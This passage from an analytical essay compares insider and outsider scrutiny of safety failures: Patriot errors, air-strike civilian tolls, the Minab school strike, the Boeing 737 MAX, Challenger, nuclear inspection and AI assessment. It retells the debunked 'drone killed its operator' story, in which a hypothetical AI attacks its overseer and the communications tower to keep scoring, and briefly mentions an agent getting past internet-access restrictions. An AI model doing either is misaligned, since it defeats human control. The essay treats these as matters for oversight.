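Because of a timing error, the Patriot radar at Dhahran looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position. Two weeks earlier, Israeli crews had noticed that their Patriots lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous running and had told the Americans. The Army warned its batteries about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. Corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Israelis could find the fault, which no outsider with a video camera could have done, because they operated the same weapon and so were insiders too.

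### Patriots against friendly aircraft, 2003

The Army had improved the Patriot by the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts whom the Pentagon appoints to advise it, judged the system's performance against ballistic missiles a substantial success. The critics' findings from 1991 were a poor guide to how well the newer version worked against those missiles. But Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March, killing both its crew, and a US Navy Hornet on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Between those dates, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his plane, but nobody died.

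The system classified what its radar detected and recommended whether to fire, or fired by itself if the crew had set it to do so. The software classified the Tornado as an enemy missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes in *Army of None* (2018) how the Hornet was shot down. The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the launchers made ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, this caused it to fire.

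A British board of inquiry reported on the Tornado in 2004. It blamed, among other things, the Patriot system's broad criteria for recognising radar-homing missiles and the crew's training, but it also thought the Tornado's own identification signal had probably failed. The Defense Science Board, which published a summary of its findings in January 2005, found that the identification signals meant to protect friendly aircraft worked badly, that Patriot units knew too little about what else was in the sky, and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control.

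The board also pointed to the volume of air traffic. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. If every aircraft had passed every unit once, there would have been about 2.5 million chances for a mistake (41,000 × 60), and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three incidents. The calculation is crude because no aircraft passed every unit, but it shows why a system can look excellent in testing and still kill friendly pilots in a large war.

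Insiders and outsiders soon agreed about what had happened in this case, since the downed aircraft were American and British. The awkward question was whether the Army should have known about the danger earlier. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with long experience of the Patriot, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that tests before the war had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, and that the Army had not dealt with the problem properly. If he is right, insiders had recognised the danger, but the warning had not reached anyone who acted on it. The Defense Science Board wrote a critical report even though the Pentagon appoints its members. As a partly independent reviewer with full access, it did better here than outsiders with cameras could have done.

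### Air strikes on Islamic State

In 2014 a US-led coalition began bombing Islamic State, the jihadist group that had captured large parts of Iraq and Syria. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, about one in 157.

The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal checked this on the ground. In *The Uncounted* (2017), published in The New York Times Magazine, they describe visiting the sites of nearly 150 strikes in northern Iraq between April 2016 and June 2017, soon after Islamic State had left. For their main estimate they did not use the sites where they had heard of deaths, which would have inflated the rate. They picked three areas that Islamic State had held, tried to find every air strike in them, 103 in all, and gave the coordinates and dates to the US military. They interviewed witnesses and survivors, and compared what they heard with satellite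 images, bomb fragments and local records. One in five of the coalition strikes they identified had killed a civilian:

157 / 5 ≈ 31

Khan and Gopal's investigation is the source of the claim that civilians died in strikes 31 times as often as the coalition admitted. In about half of the deadly strikes, they could find no Islamic State target nearby, and they suspected poor or outdated intelligence. In one case, the coalition watched a family's house from the air, mistook it for a headquarters and killed four people there. It then posted the video online as a successful strike on Islamic State.

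Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, called the campaign "one of the most precise air campaigns in military history". That is compatible with the survey, because earlier campaigns may have been worse. A better defence would have been that the three areas were not typical. They were populated and had seen hard fighting, and a bomb there kills more bystanders than one dropped on an oil tanker in the desert. The survey also covered around 100 strikes, so sampling error alone means the rate could be anywhere between about 12% and 28%. The figure of 31 times the official rate therefore shouldn't be taken as a measurement for the whole war. But even 12% would be about 19 times the official rate, and the areas would have to be extremely unusual to explain a gap that size.

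Most of the gap probably comes from how the two sides investigated. Aircraft video can't show who is inside a building, and the military rarely sent anyone to the site. In January 2022 RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published a review that Congress had required. It found considerable weaknesses in how the military investigated civilian harm, and found that the military's standard for accepting a report of civilian deaths as credible was higher in practice than it claimed. RAND did not repeat the ground survey, so it didn't confirm the figure of 31, but the problems it found would lead to an undercount. Outsiders had been right about the direction of the error. In response, the Pentagon adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm that August and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

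### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the branch of Iran's armed forces that protects its political system, and had once been part of that base. The teachers had heard that Tehran was being bombed and were phoning parents to fetch their children when the missiles hit.

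Outsiders had an unusually hard time checking what had happened because Iran shut down the internet and kept out most foreign reporters, and families feared punishment if they talked. On 9 March, AFP reported in *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) that it still could not independently verify the circumstances or the death toll. Investigators therefore relied on satellite images, videos and telephone interviews.

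By then, outsiders had already established much about the strike. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* reported that satellite images showed a wall between the school and the base from 2015, separate entrances by early 2016, and later an outdoor play area. A video that appeared on 8 March showed a missile hitting a building near the school. Eight munitions experts identified the missile as a Tomahawk, which neither Iran nor Israel has. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* described signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long. Its title suggests that any analyst could have found the school's website with a search engine.

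Early outside work varied in quality. On 3 March, Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) reached its conclusion before anyone had identified the missile. The missile does seem to have been aimed at the building, as a UN inquiry later found, but whoever chose the target may have believed it was a military site. "Deliberate" could mean either aiming at the building or knowingly attacking a school.

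The official account was much less accurate. President Trump blamed Iran and suggested on 9 March that it might have Tomahawks. The next day Hegseth said that Iranians were firing missiles from schools. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, probably because of outdated targeting data, and Michigan Public (2026) reported that the military had opened a formal investigation. A day later, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) responded that using such old data was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. Outsiders needed eight days to link an American weapon to the compound, but according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the strike was an American mistake.

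The death toll is still uncertain, and Iran's government had an interest in the figure. Iran's football team wore "168" pins at the World Cup. Airwars, a London group that tracks deaths in air strikes, spent months checking names, and the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* reports the group's results. Drop Site News, an American outlet, interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, and WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives its count.

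| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors in Minab, end of the first day | At least 108 bodies, probably an undercount | Not given |
| Iranian state media | 168, or 175 or 182 in some reports | Most, or 168 |
| Airwars | 157 named, at most 168 | 123 |
| Drop Site News | At least 156 | 120 |

The count of 182 comes from The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which cites state media for 168 dead children and 14 dead teachers. Someone seems to have mistaken the total death toll for the number of children. The best estimate is about 157 dead, including about 120 children, because the independent counts are close to each other and Airwars has names. Airwars also identified 26 staff members and five parents. In this strike, unlike those on Islamic State, one government reported too many deaths and another reported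 none.

### What had gone wrong?

Almost everything known about the cause comes from American officials who spoke anonymously. The Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of possible targets, and each entry has an agency that must keep it up to date. The database still listed the school's site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In 2019 analysts noticed that the site had changed, but they recorded this in a system that did not connect to the main database. The Associated Press was told that one analyst had identified the building as a school. The New York Times also found that Iran's navy had not been a high priority for the agency, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

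The officials' accounts are not fully consistent. One person told the Washington Post that the building had been listed as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. NDTV reported that planners used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school, although a commercial image from 2018 shows a football pitch and painted walls. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there. Relying on an old label would be a different mistake from relying on a tip about a commander, and would need a different fix.

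Three sources told CNN that staff had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development software to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". This is the most damaging report because it means that people who could stop the strike had been warned of the danger. It also supports the UN mission's conclusion that the United States had acted recklessly, not just negligently. The mission had inferred what officials knew because it could not see American records. The US State Department dismissed the findings as not credible and called the UN's Human Rights Council antisemitic and anti-American, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

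Fewer people were looking for such errors than before. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's from ten people to one. No specialist from these teams reviewed the Minab site, though the rules did not require it. The cuts also stopped the Civilian Protection Center's work to correct the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools and other protected places. Wes Bryant, who worked at the center, told the Associated Press that everyone knew the list was out of date, which means the problem began before the cuts.

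### Did AI choose the school?

Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether Maven picked the school in Minab as a target. Maven suggested and ranked targets for the opening strikes of the war with Iran, but planners had been preparing for that war for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Hundreds of locations were also added to the target list in the last weeks before the war, and it isn't clear whether the school was one of them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

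AI more plausibly contributed by making people check less. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to notice outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame. After the strike, Palantir reportedly changed the software to recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. This suggests that it was reasonable to want such checks from Maven, though the software did not provide them at the time.

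Bloomberg and CNN describe two different failures. Better software would help if the program raised no alerts and staff took that to mean there was no problem, but if staff overrode alerts to save time, it would give them more alerts to override. The two accounts could both be true of different programs, since the reports don't make clear whether the alerts appeared in Maven. Settling this would require logs showing when the site entered the list, how high Maven ranked it, which alerts appeared and how long a human looked at it before approving the strike. If anyone has these logs, the Pentagon does.

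An old database and a hurried planner could have produced the same strike without AI. Maven was built to help a commander who wants a thousand targets on the first day. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have exceedingly little time to check each target. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, said that in his experience civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI could speed up this kind of error. He thought it mattered most whether anyone checked the results afterwards.

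### The inquiry nobody has published

Central Command carried out the Iran school strike, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, ordered the investigation. In July the command was still reviewing the findings. That month, the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that a separate review of the intelligence had been delayed. Members of Congress also demanded the results in July, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Trump had said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States had carried out the strike.

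By October, officials were saying that the report had been nearly complete for months and that Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had yet to release its findings, and the United States has still not formally accepted responsibility.

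Congress may force the Pentagon to hand over the final report. The House's version of the annual defence bill would require this within 30 days of the report's completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language. The House wording has a weakness, because the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still going on, and the 30 days would not begin until it says the report is complete. Negotiators had not agreed on the bill by mid-November, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The Democrats, who take over both houses in January, have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon.

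On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. The military first defended the strike, but The New York Times published video evidence that the target had been an aid worker. Within three weeks of the strike, the Pentagon admitted its mistake and explained how it had happened. If neither outsiders nor the military can do the whole job alone, scrutiny ought to work this way, with outsiders challenging the official account and the military explaining what went wrong.

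### Outcomes, explanations and a false alarm

Outsiders measured results better than militaries in 1991, in Iraq and in Minab for much the same reason. A missile leaves a crater, a video and names on graves, and people who care about the answer can go and count them. A military can count them too, but it usually has less reason to and tends to look from the air. Outsiders have more trouble establishing the cause of an error, because the evidence about the Patriot's clock, the crew's training and the analysts' 2019 note was in records that satellite images can't show. In Minab those records reached the public only through leaks, so the explanation is still pieced together from anonymous accounts. The explanation for the Patriot accidents of 2003 came out within two years, perhaps because the dead were American and British airmen and their own governments wanted to know.

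Outsiders can count events only when something has happened in the outside world. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defence sites, while a human operator could forbid an attack. In his account, the drone learned that the operator was reducing its score and killed him. When the trainers penalised it for that, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to give orders.

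The society published a summary of the speech, and newspapers around the world reported that an AI drone had killed its operator in a test. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. No evidence of a test has appeared since.

The Air Force was right, and only insiders could have known it. The false alarm was unusual because its source, Hamilton, was an officer with the relevant job title. The journalists' error was to believe him without asking the Air Force whether the test had taken place. Hamilton still defended the concern behind his story, saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment and would not need to in order to realise that the outcome was plausible.

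## What happened in aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power?

Only the Pentagon can release the records that would explain the Minab strike. After accidents in civil aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, outsiders have often been able to read internal documents and learn what insiders knew beforehand and whom they told.

### Certifying the Boeing 737 MAX

American airlines can't carry passengers in a new model of aircraft until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civil aviation regulator, certifies its design. The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing's "authorized representatives" decide whether a design meets the FAA's rules, and are meant to act for the FAA when they do. But they still work for Boeing, so insiders carry out part of the outside review.

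The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft carried two. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, which crashed and killed all 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty sensor set it off on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed and killed 157 people.

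The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of what Boeing knew. Democratic staff wrote it and its language is harsh, but the main facts come from Boeing's emails and documents.

| Date | What happened inside Boeing |
|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes four seconds. |
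| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative concurred. |
| December 2015 | An authorized representative asked whether the failure of one sensor could cause trouble. |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful MCAS. Within hours, Boeing got the FAA's permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. |
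| June 2016 | After a test flight, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Colleagues discounted them. |

At least four authorized representatives knew about the simulator test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required them to. Even within the company, the people who could see the danger were not the ones who could act on it. The chief project engineer, who approved the more powerful version, told the committee he had not known that it depended on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had failed to stop it in time.

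Boeing also had a financial reason to keep quiet. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. The discount could have cost Boeing up to nearly $400 million. In a 2016 survey by Boeing, 39% of the authorized representatives who replied reported "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

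These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Engineers on a new aircraft raise many questions, most of which have harmless answers, and one Boeing engineer seems to have sincerely thought that repeated activation was not a safety matter. The simulator result is harder to excuse, because Boeing recorded it in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018.

### Fifteen more crashes

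After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to respond if the tail began pushing the aircraft's nose down by itself. It deleted the name MCAS from the draft warning, and its administrator later said that an unfamiliar name might have confused pilots in an emergency. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, even with this warning, the fleet could have more than 15 further fatal crashes over about 30 years, killing more than 2,900 people, if the fault was not corrected. It let the aircraft keep flying because it expected Boeing to fix the software by July 2019.

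That sounds indefensible, but the same estimate suggests why officials may have felt able to wait. It assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft, and only 387 were in service by March. Roughly:

15 crashes / (4,800 aircraft × 30 years) ≈ 1 crash per 9,600 aircraft-years

387 aircraft × 0.25 years ≈ 97 aircraft-years

On these figures, the chance of another crash in the three months after the estimate was only about 1 in 100, but one happened. The agency may have been very unlucky, but more likely it was wrong to assume that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to react properly. When it made the estimate, two crews were known to have faced a false activation, both on the same Lion Air aircraft. One crashed, and the other had recovered the day before only because a third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, realised what to do.

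The FAA would not tell the committee which officials had known about the estimate. The agency's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, said he was not familiar with the details. A separate FAA review, drafted in February 2019, found that Boeing had broken no rules in certifying MCAS.

### Who grounded it first

| Date in March 2019 | Who stopped the aircraft flying |
|---|---|
| 11th | China, then Ethiopia and Indonesia |
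| 12th | Singapore, Australia, Britain and then the European Union, among others |
| 13th | New Zealand, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam and Canada, among others, and finally the United States |

The South China Morning Post's *China taking lead to ground Boeing 737 MAX 8 signals challenge* reported that Chinese officials felt American officials and Boeing had equivocated for months when asked about safety after the first crash. Most of the early groundings were in Asia and Africa (PaxEx.Aero, 2019). The decisions by Britain and Australia were a bigger break with the past, according to Fortune (2019), because American allies had followed the FAA's judgement for decades.

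On the evening of the 12th, the FAA said no other authority had given it data that would justify a grounding, which may well have been true. The foreign regulators knew less about MCAS than the FAA did, but they thought two similar crashes of a new model within five months were enough to act on. Waiting for proof risked another fatal crash, which would be worse than the money lost by grounding a sound aircraft for a few weeks. The FAA changed its mind on the 13th, partly on evidence from Boeing, which had shown it the flight paths of the two aircraft side by side and described a part recovered from the wreckage.

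China also had a political motive to contradict Washington, and a country that often grounded aircraft for political reasons would raise many false alarms. That concern doesn't apply to Australia, Britain or Canada.

### What the other regulators concluded

In June 2019 the FAA set up a panel of 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, including those of China and the European Union. Christopher Hart, a former head of the US accident investigation board, chaired it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe if oversight is adequate. Most aviation authorities delegate because it gives them access to the industry's expertise.

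The panel found the FAA's oversight of MCAS inadequate. The agency knew too little about the system to judge independently whether Boeing was checking it properly. Boeing's papers described MCAS in fragments, and nobody submitted an evaluation of it as a whole. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was probably short of staff, and some of its engineers had limited experience of key parts of the aircraft. The panel also heard of signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

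Its broadest conclusion was that an aircraft can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because rules can't anticipate every way complex automated systems may interact. That explains how the FAA's draft review could find no violation in a system that had just contributed to an airliner crash.

The panel was only partly an outside body, since the FAA commissioned it and had members on it. It could not judge whether mechanics had suitable training, because it had no maintenance experts. But it had access to Boeing's documents for two weeks, and it reached much the same view of the FAA's oversight as the congressional staff did.

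Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command and could cause a disaster if they failed. The FAA can still delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees, but it must approve each person who acts for it, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The law also extended whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

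The law barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting crews to faults. The 737 was the only Boeing airliner family without one. When the deadline arrived, Congress exempted the two MAX versions still awaiting certification, on condition that Boeing make other safety improvements. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the law reported a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff over safety.

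### Engineers and managers at NASA

NASA's engineers and managers were similarly split over the risk of shuttle flights decades earlier. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. President Reagan appointed a commission of inquiry, whose members included the physicist Richard Feynman. In an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), Feynman wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates and managers the lower ones.

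The managers' figure meant that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose one. Feynman compared it with the record of earlier rockets. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25, and thought that great care might bring the rate for solid rockets slightly below 1 in 100. The managers answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". This answer describes how safe the shuttle needed to be and gives no evidence that it was that safe.

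Later flights allow a fairer comparison than NASA had in 1986. The shuttles flew 135 missions and NASA lost two, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the engineers were right, the chance of at least two losses was

1 − 0.99¹³⁵ − 135 × 0.01 × 0.99¹³⁴ ≈ 0.39

so two losses would be unsurprising. On the managers' figure the chance was about one in a million.

The division between engineers and managers is slightly too neat, because engineers also disagreed with each other. Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of a shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 300. Engineers at the company that made the engines put it at 1 in 10,000, which was still higher than the estimate from NASA's managers. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

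The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching because cold might stiffen the rubber seals between the boosters' sections. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. The commission found that the people who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' continued opposition.

At a televised hearing, Feynman cooled a piece of the seal's rubber in iced water and showed that it lost its spring. The idea started with an insider, though the demonstration became famous as an outsider's insight. Another commissioner, General Donald Kutyna, had prompted Feynman to think about cold and rubber. Kutyna told Popular Mechanics decades later that Sally Ride, an astronaut who also sat on the commission, had silently handed him a NASA document showing how the seals stiffened in the cold.

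Some people at NASA and Thiokol already believed what the Challenger commission later found. The commission gave them someone to tell, and made it hard for their superiors to ignore what they said. A company's or an army's official estimate of a danger may similarly be the view of the people with the most authority, so an outside assessor should separately ask the working engineers for their own estimates.

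The benefit did not last. While Columbia was in orbit in 2003, engineers worried that foam had damaged its wing at launch and asked for pictures, but managers did not pursue the request. The investigation board saw the same failure to listen to engineers as before the loss of Challenger.

### Living at the plant

Inquiries begin after people have died, whereas nuclear power relies more on outsiders who are present beforehand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission began stationing resident inspectors at power plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, when part of a reactor core melted. It has normally kept at least two at each site. These government employees have offices inside the plant and watch its daily operation. The commission moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Federal rules give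 them the same immediate access as regular employees and forbid the operator to warn its staff that an inspector is coming.

In December 1979 the utilities also created a check of their own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other plants to examine each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plant but keeps the report confidential. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that an accident at any one plant could turn the public against them all, so each utility has a reason to care how the others run their plants. Chief executives learn one another's grades, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums.

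Since the early 1980s, emergency shutdowns of American reactors have fallen from several a year per reactor to fewer than one, and the plants run much more of the time. It is hard to say how much either kind of checking contributed, because every plant got resident inspectors and INPO reviews at about the same time, along with new rules and better training after Three Mile Island. No comparable group of plants went without these changes. Financial incentives probably mattered too. The economist Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety improved at reactors after regulated utilities sold them to companies that earned more when the reactors ran without interruption.

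Jonathan Feinstein studied more than 1,000 inspections at 17 reactors for a 1989 article in the Journal of Political Economy and estimated that some inspectors caught far more violations than others. GAO found in 2013 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's western region had recorded minor violations at more than two and a half times the rate of its southeastern region. That gap probably reflects differences among inspectors as much as differences among plants.

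The worst known failure was at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002 workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had been growing for years, even though the plant had resident inspectors and INPO reviews.

Utilities can ignore confidential reviews. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator shut it down in 1987, after learning that operators slept in the control room. INPO then put pressure on the utility's board, and the utility's top executives left. Rees argues that INPO's influence depends on having the regulator behind it. Confidentiality also has an advantage, since plant staff may speak more openly to colleagues from another utility than to someone who can fine them. The peer reviewers are hard to classify as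 insiders or outsiders, because they answer to the industry but not to the plant they visit.

### Investigators who can demand the records

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. It doesn't write or enforce safety rules, so it has no earlier decision of its own to defend, as the FAA did after certifying the 737 MAX. It can subpoena documents and testimony. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, most of which the recipients adopt, though it can't force them to. Litigants can't use its conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so companies risk less by cooperating.

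The board also uses engineers from manufacturers and airlines to help gather the facts, but it excludes the companies' lawyers and writes the conclusions alone. In a study the board commissioned, RAND warned in 2000 that this arrangement could create conflicts of interest in complicated cases. But the board needs the manufacturers' knowledge, and it can remove a company that breaks its rules.

The National Transportation Safety Board showed both its power and its limits after a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in January 2024. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers had left out the bolts that should have held the panel. After Boeing discussed the case with reporters, the board cut off the company's access to information from the investigation. But Boeing could find no record of the work on the panel, and its factory had recorded over the security video, so the board could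 not obtain either by subpoena.

People also don't always learn from good investigations. In November 2014 the National Transportation Safety Board reported on a battery fire aboard a Boeing 787, then also a new aircraft. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out that the board found inadequate testing, flawed technical assumptions and lax oversight by the FAA. The FAA certified the 737 MAX 28 months later.

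### How much of this applies to AI?

Resident inspectors at nuclear plants are the closest precedent for embedded assessment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites them along with inspectors in banking and meat production, and reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. A company can withdraw that promise, but a nuclear operator is legally required to admit its inspector. The investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 was also weaker than an NTSB inquiry, because the company set its scope and the investigators could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data.

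Peer review would be harder for AI developers to copy. When American utilities founded INPO, most had a local monopoly and lost nothing by showing a neighbour how they ran their plant. AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. But they share some of the nuclear industry's exposure, because a disaster at one company would probably bring strict rules for all of them.

Aviation and nuclear inspectors also have agreed standards to check against. An airliner's designers must show that any failure that would destroy it is "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean about one in a billion flight hours. There is no agreed limit on how likely an AI agent may be to break into other companies' computers, and Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as nascent. An inspector at an AI company could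 report that something looked dangerous, but often could not point to a rule that the company had broken. Standards alone would not be enough, since MCAS met the FAA's standards and AI systems are much less predictable than MCAS.

Another difference is that AI has no count of serious accidents comparable to those for airliners and rockets. The international panel could state that airliners had averaged one fatal crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years, and Feynman could check the managers' estimate against nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights. The nuclear industry has had few serious accidents, so it counts emergency shutdowns and other warning signs. AI developers could count similar events, such as an agent getting past a restriction on its internet access, but they would have to agree on what to include.

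AI also changes much faster than aircraft do. A major airliner certification takes about five years, and even at that pace Boeing's safety papers did not keep up with changes to MCAS. A peer review every two years would miss several generations of AI models, so Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with public reports at least every quarter. A resident inspector could do this, but a team visiting for a week could not.

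Finally, outsiders can see when a plane crashes. China could tell without access to Boeing that two new aircraft of the same model had crashed within five months. The attack on Hugging Face became public because it reached another company's computers, but an AI system that gives slightly worse medical advice to one group of patients might harm more people without producing any single event to investigate. The law also requires aircraft to carry flight recorders. Without a similar requirement to keep AI agents' logs, an accident board for AI could lack the records it needs, as investigators did when they asked Boeing for its paperwork on the missing bolts.

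## Does it matter who pays the outside assessor?

The government pays the resident inspector at a nuclear plant, but in most industries the company picks and pays its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be hired again therefore has a reason to write something the company will like. It is hard to tell how much this changes what auditors write because usually nobody repeats their measurements, but a group of economists did so in the Indian state of Gujarat.

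### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). The state's High Court responded by ordering highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. A certified firm visited the plant three times a year, sampled its waste water and boiler smoke, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The plant chose and paid the firm, though there were safeguards on paper: a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could strike off a firm that filed false reports.

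Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then $480) for an audit. Most of the plants made textiles, and a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the readings they reported. The economists call these auditors third parties, but they were second parties because the plants chose and paid them.

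The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, 233 plants chosen at random entered a new system, and the other 240 stayed in the ordinary one. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

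Near the end of the second year the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning their auditors. The approximate results, calculated from the researchers' estimates, were:

| System | Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | Same, according to rechecks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central pool, rechecks | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

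False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Judged by the auditors' reports alone, the plants in the new system would have seemed dirtier, though they were probably a little cleaner. A company that lets in honest assessors can therefore look worse than a competitor that doesn't.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants it was randomly assigned than at plants that had chosen it. So the new system didn't simply attract more honest auditors.

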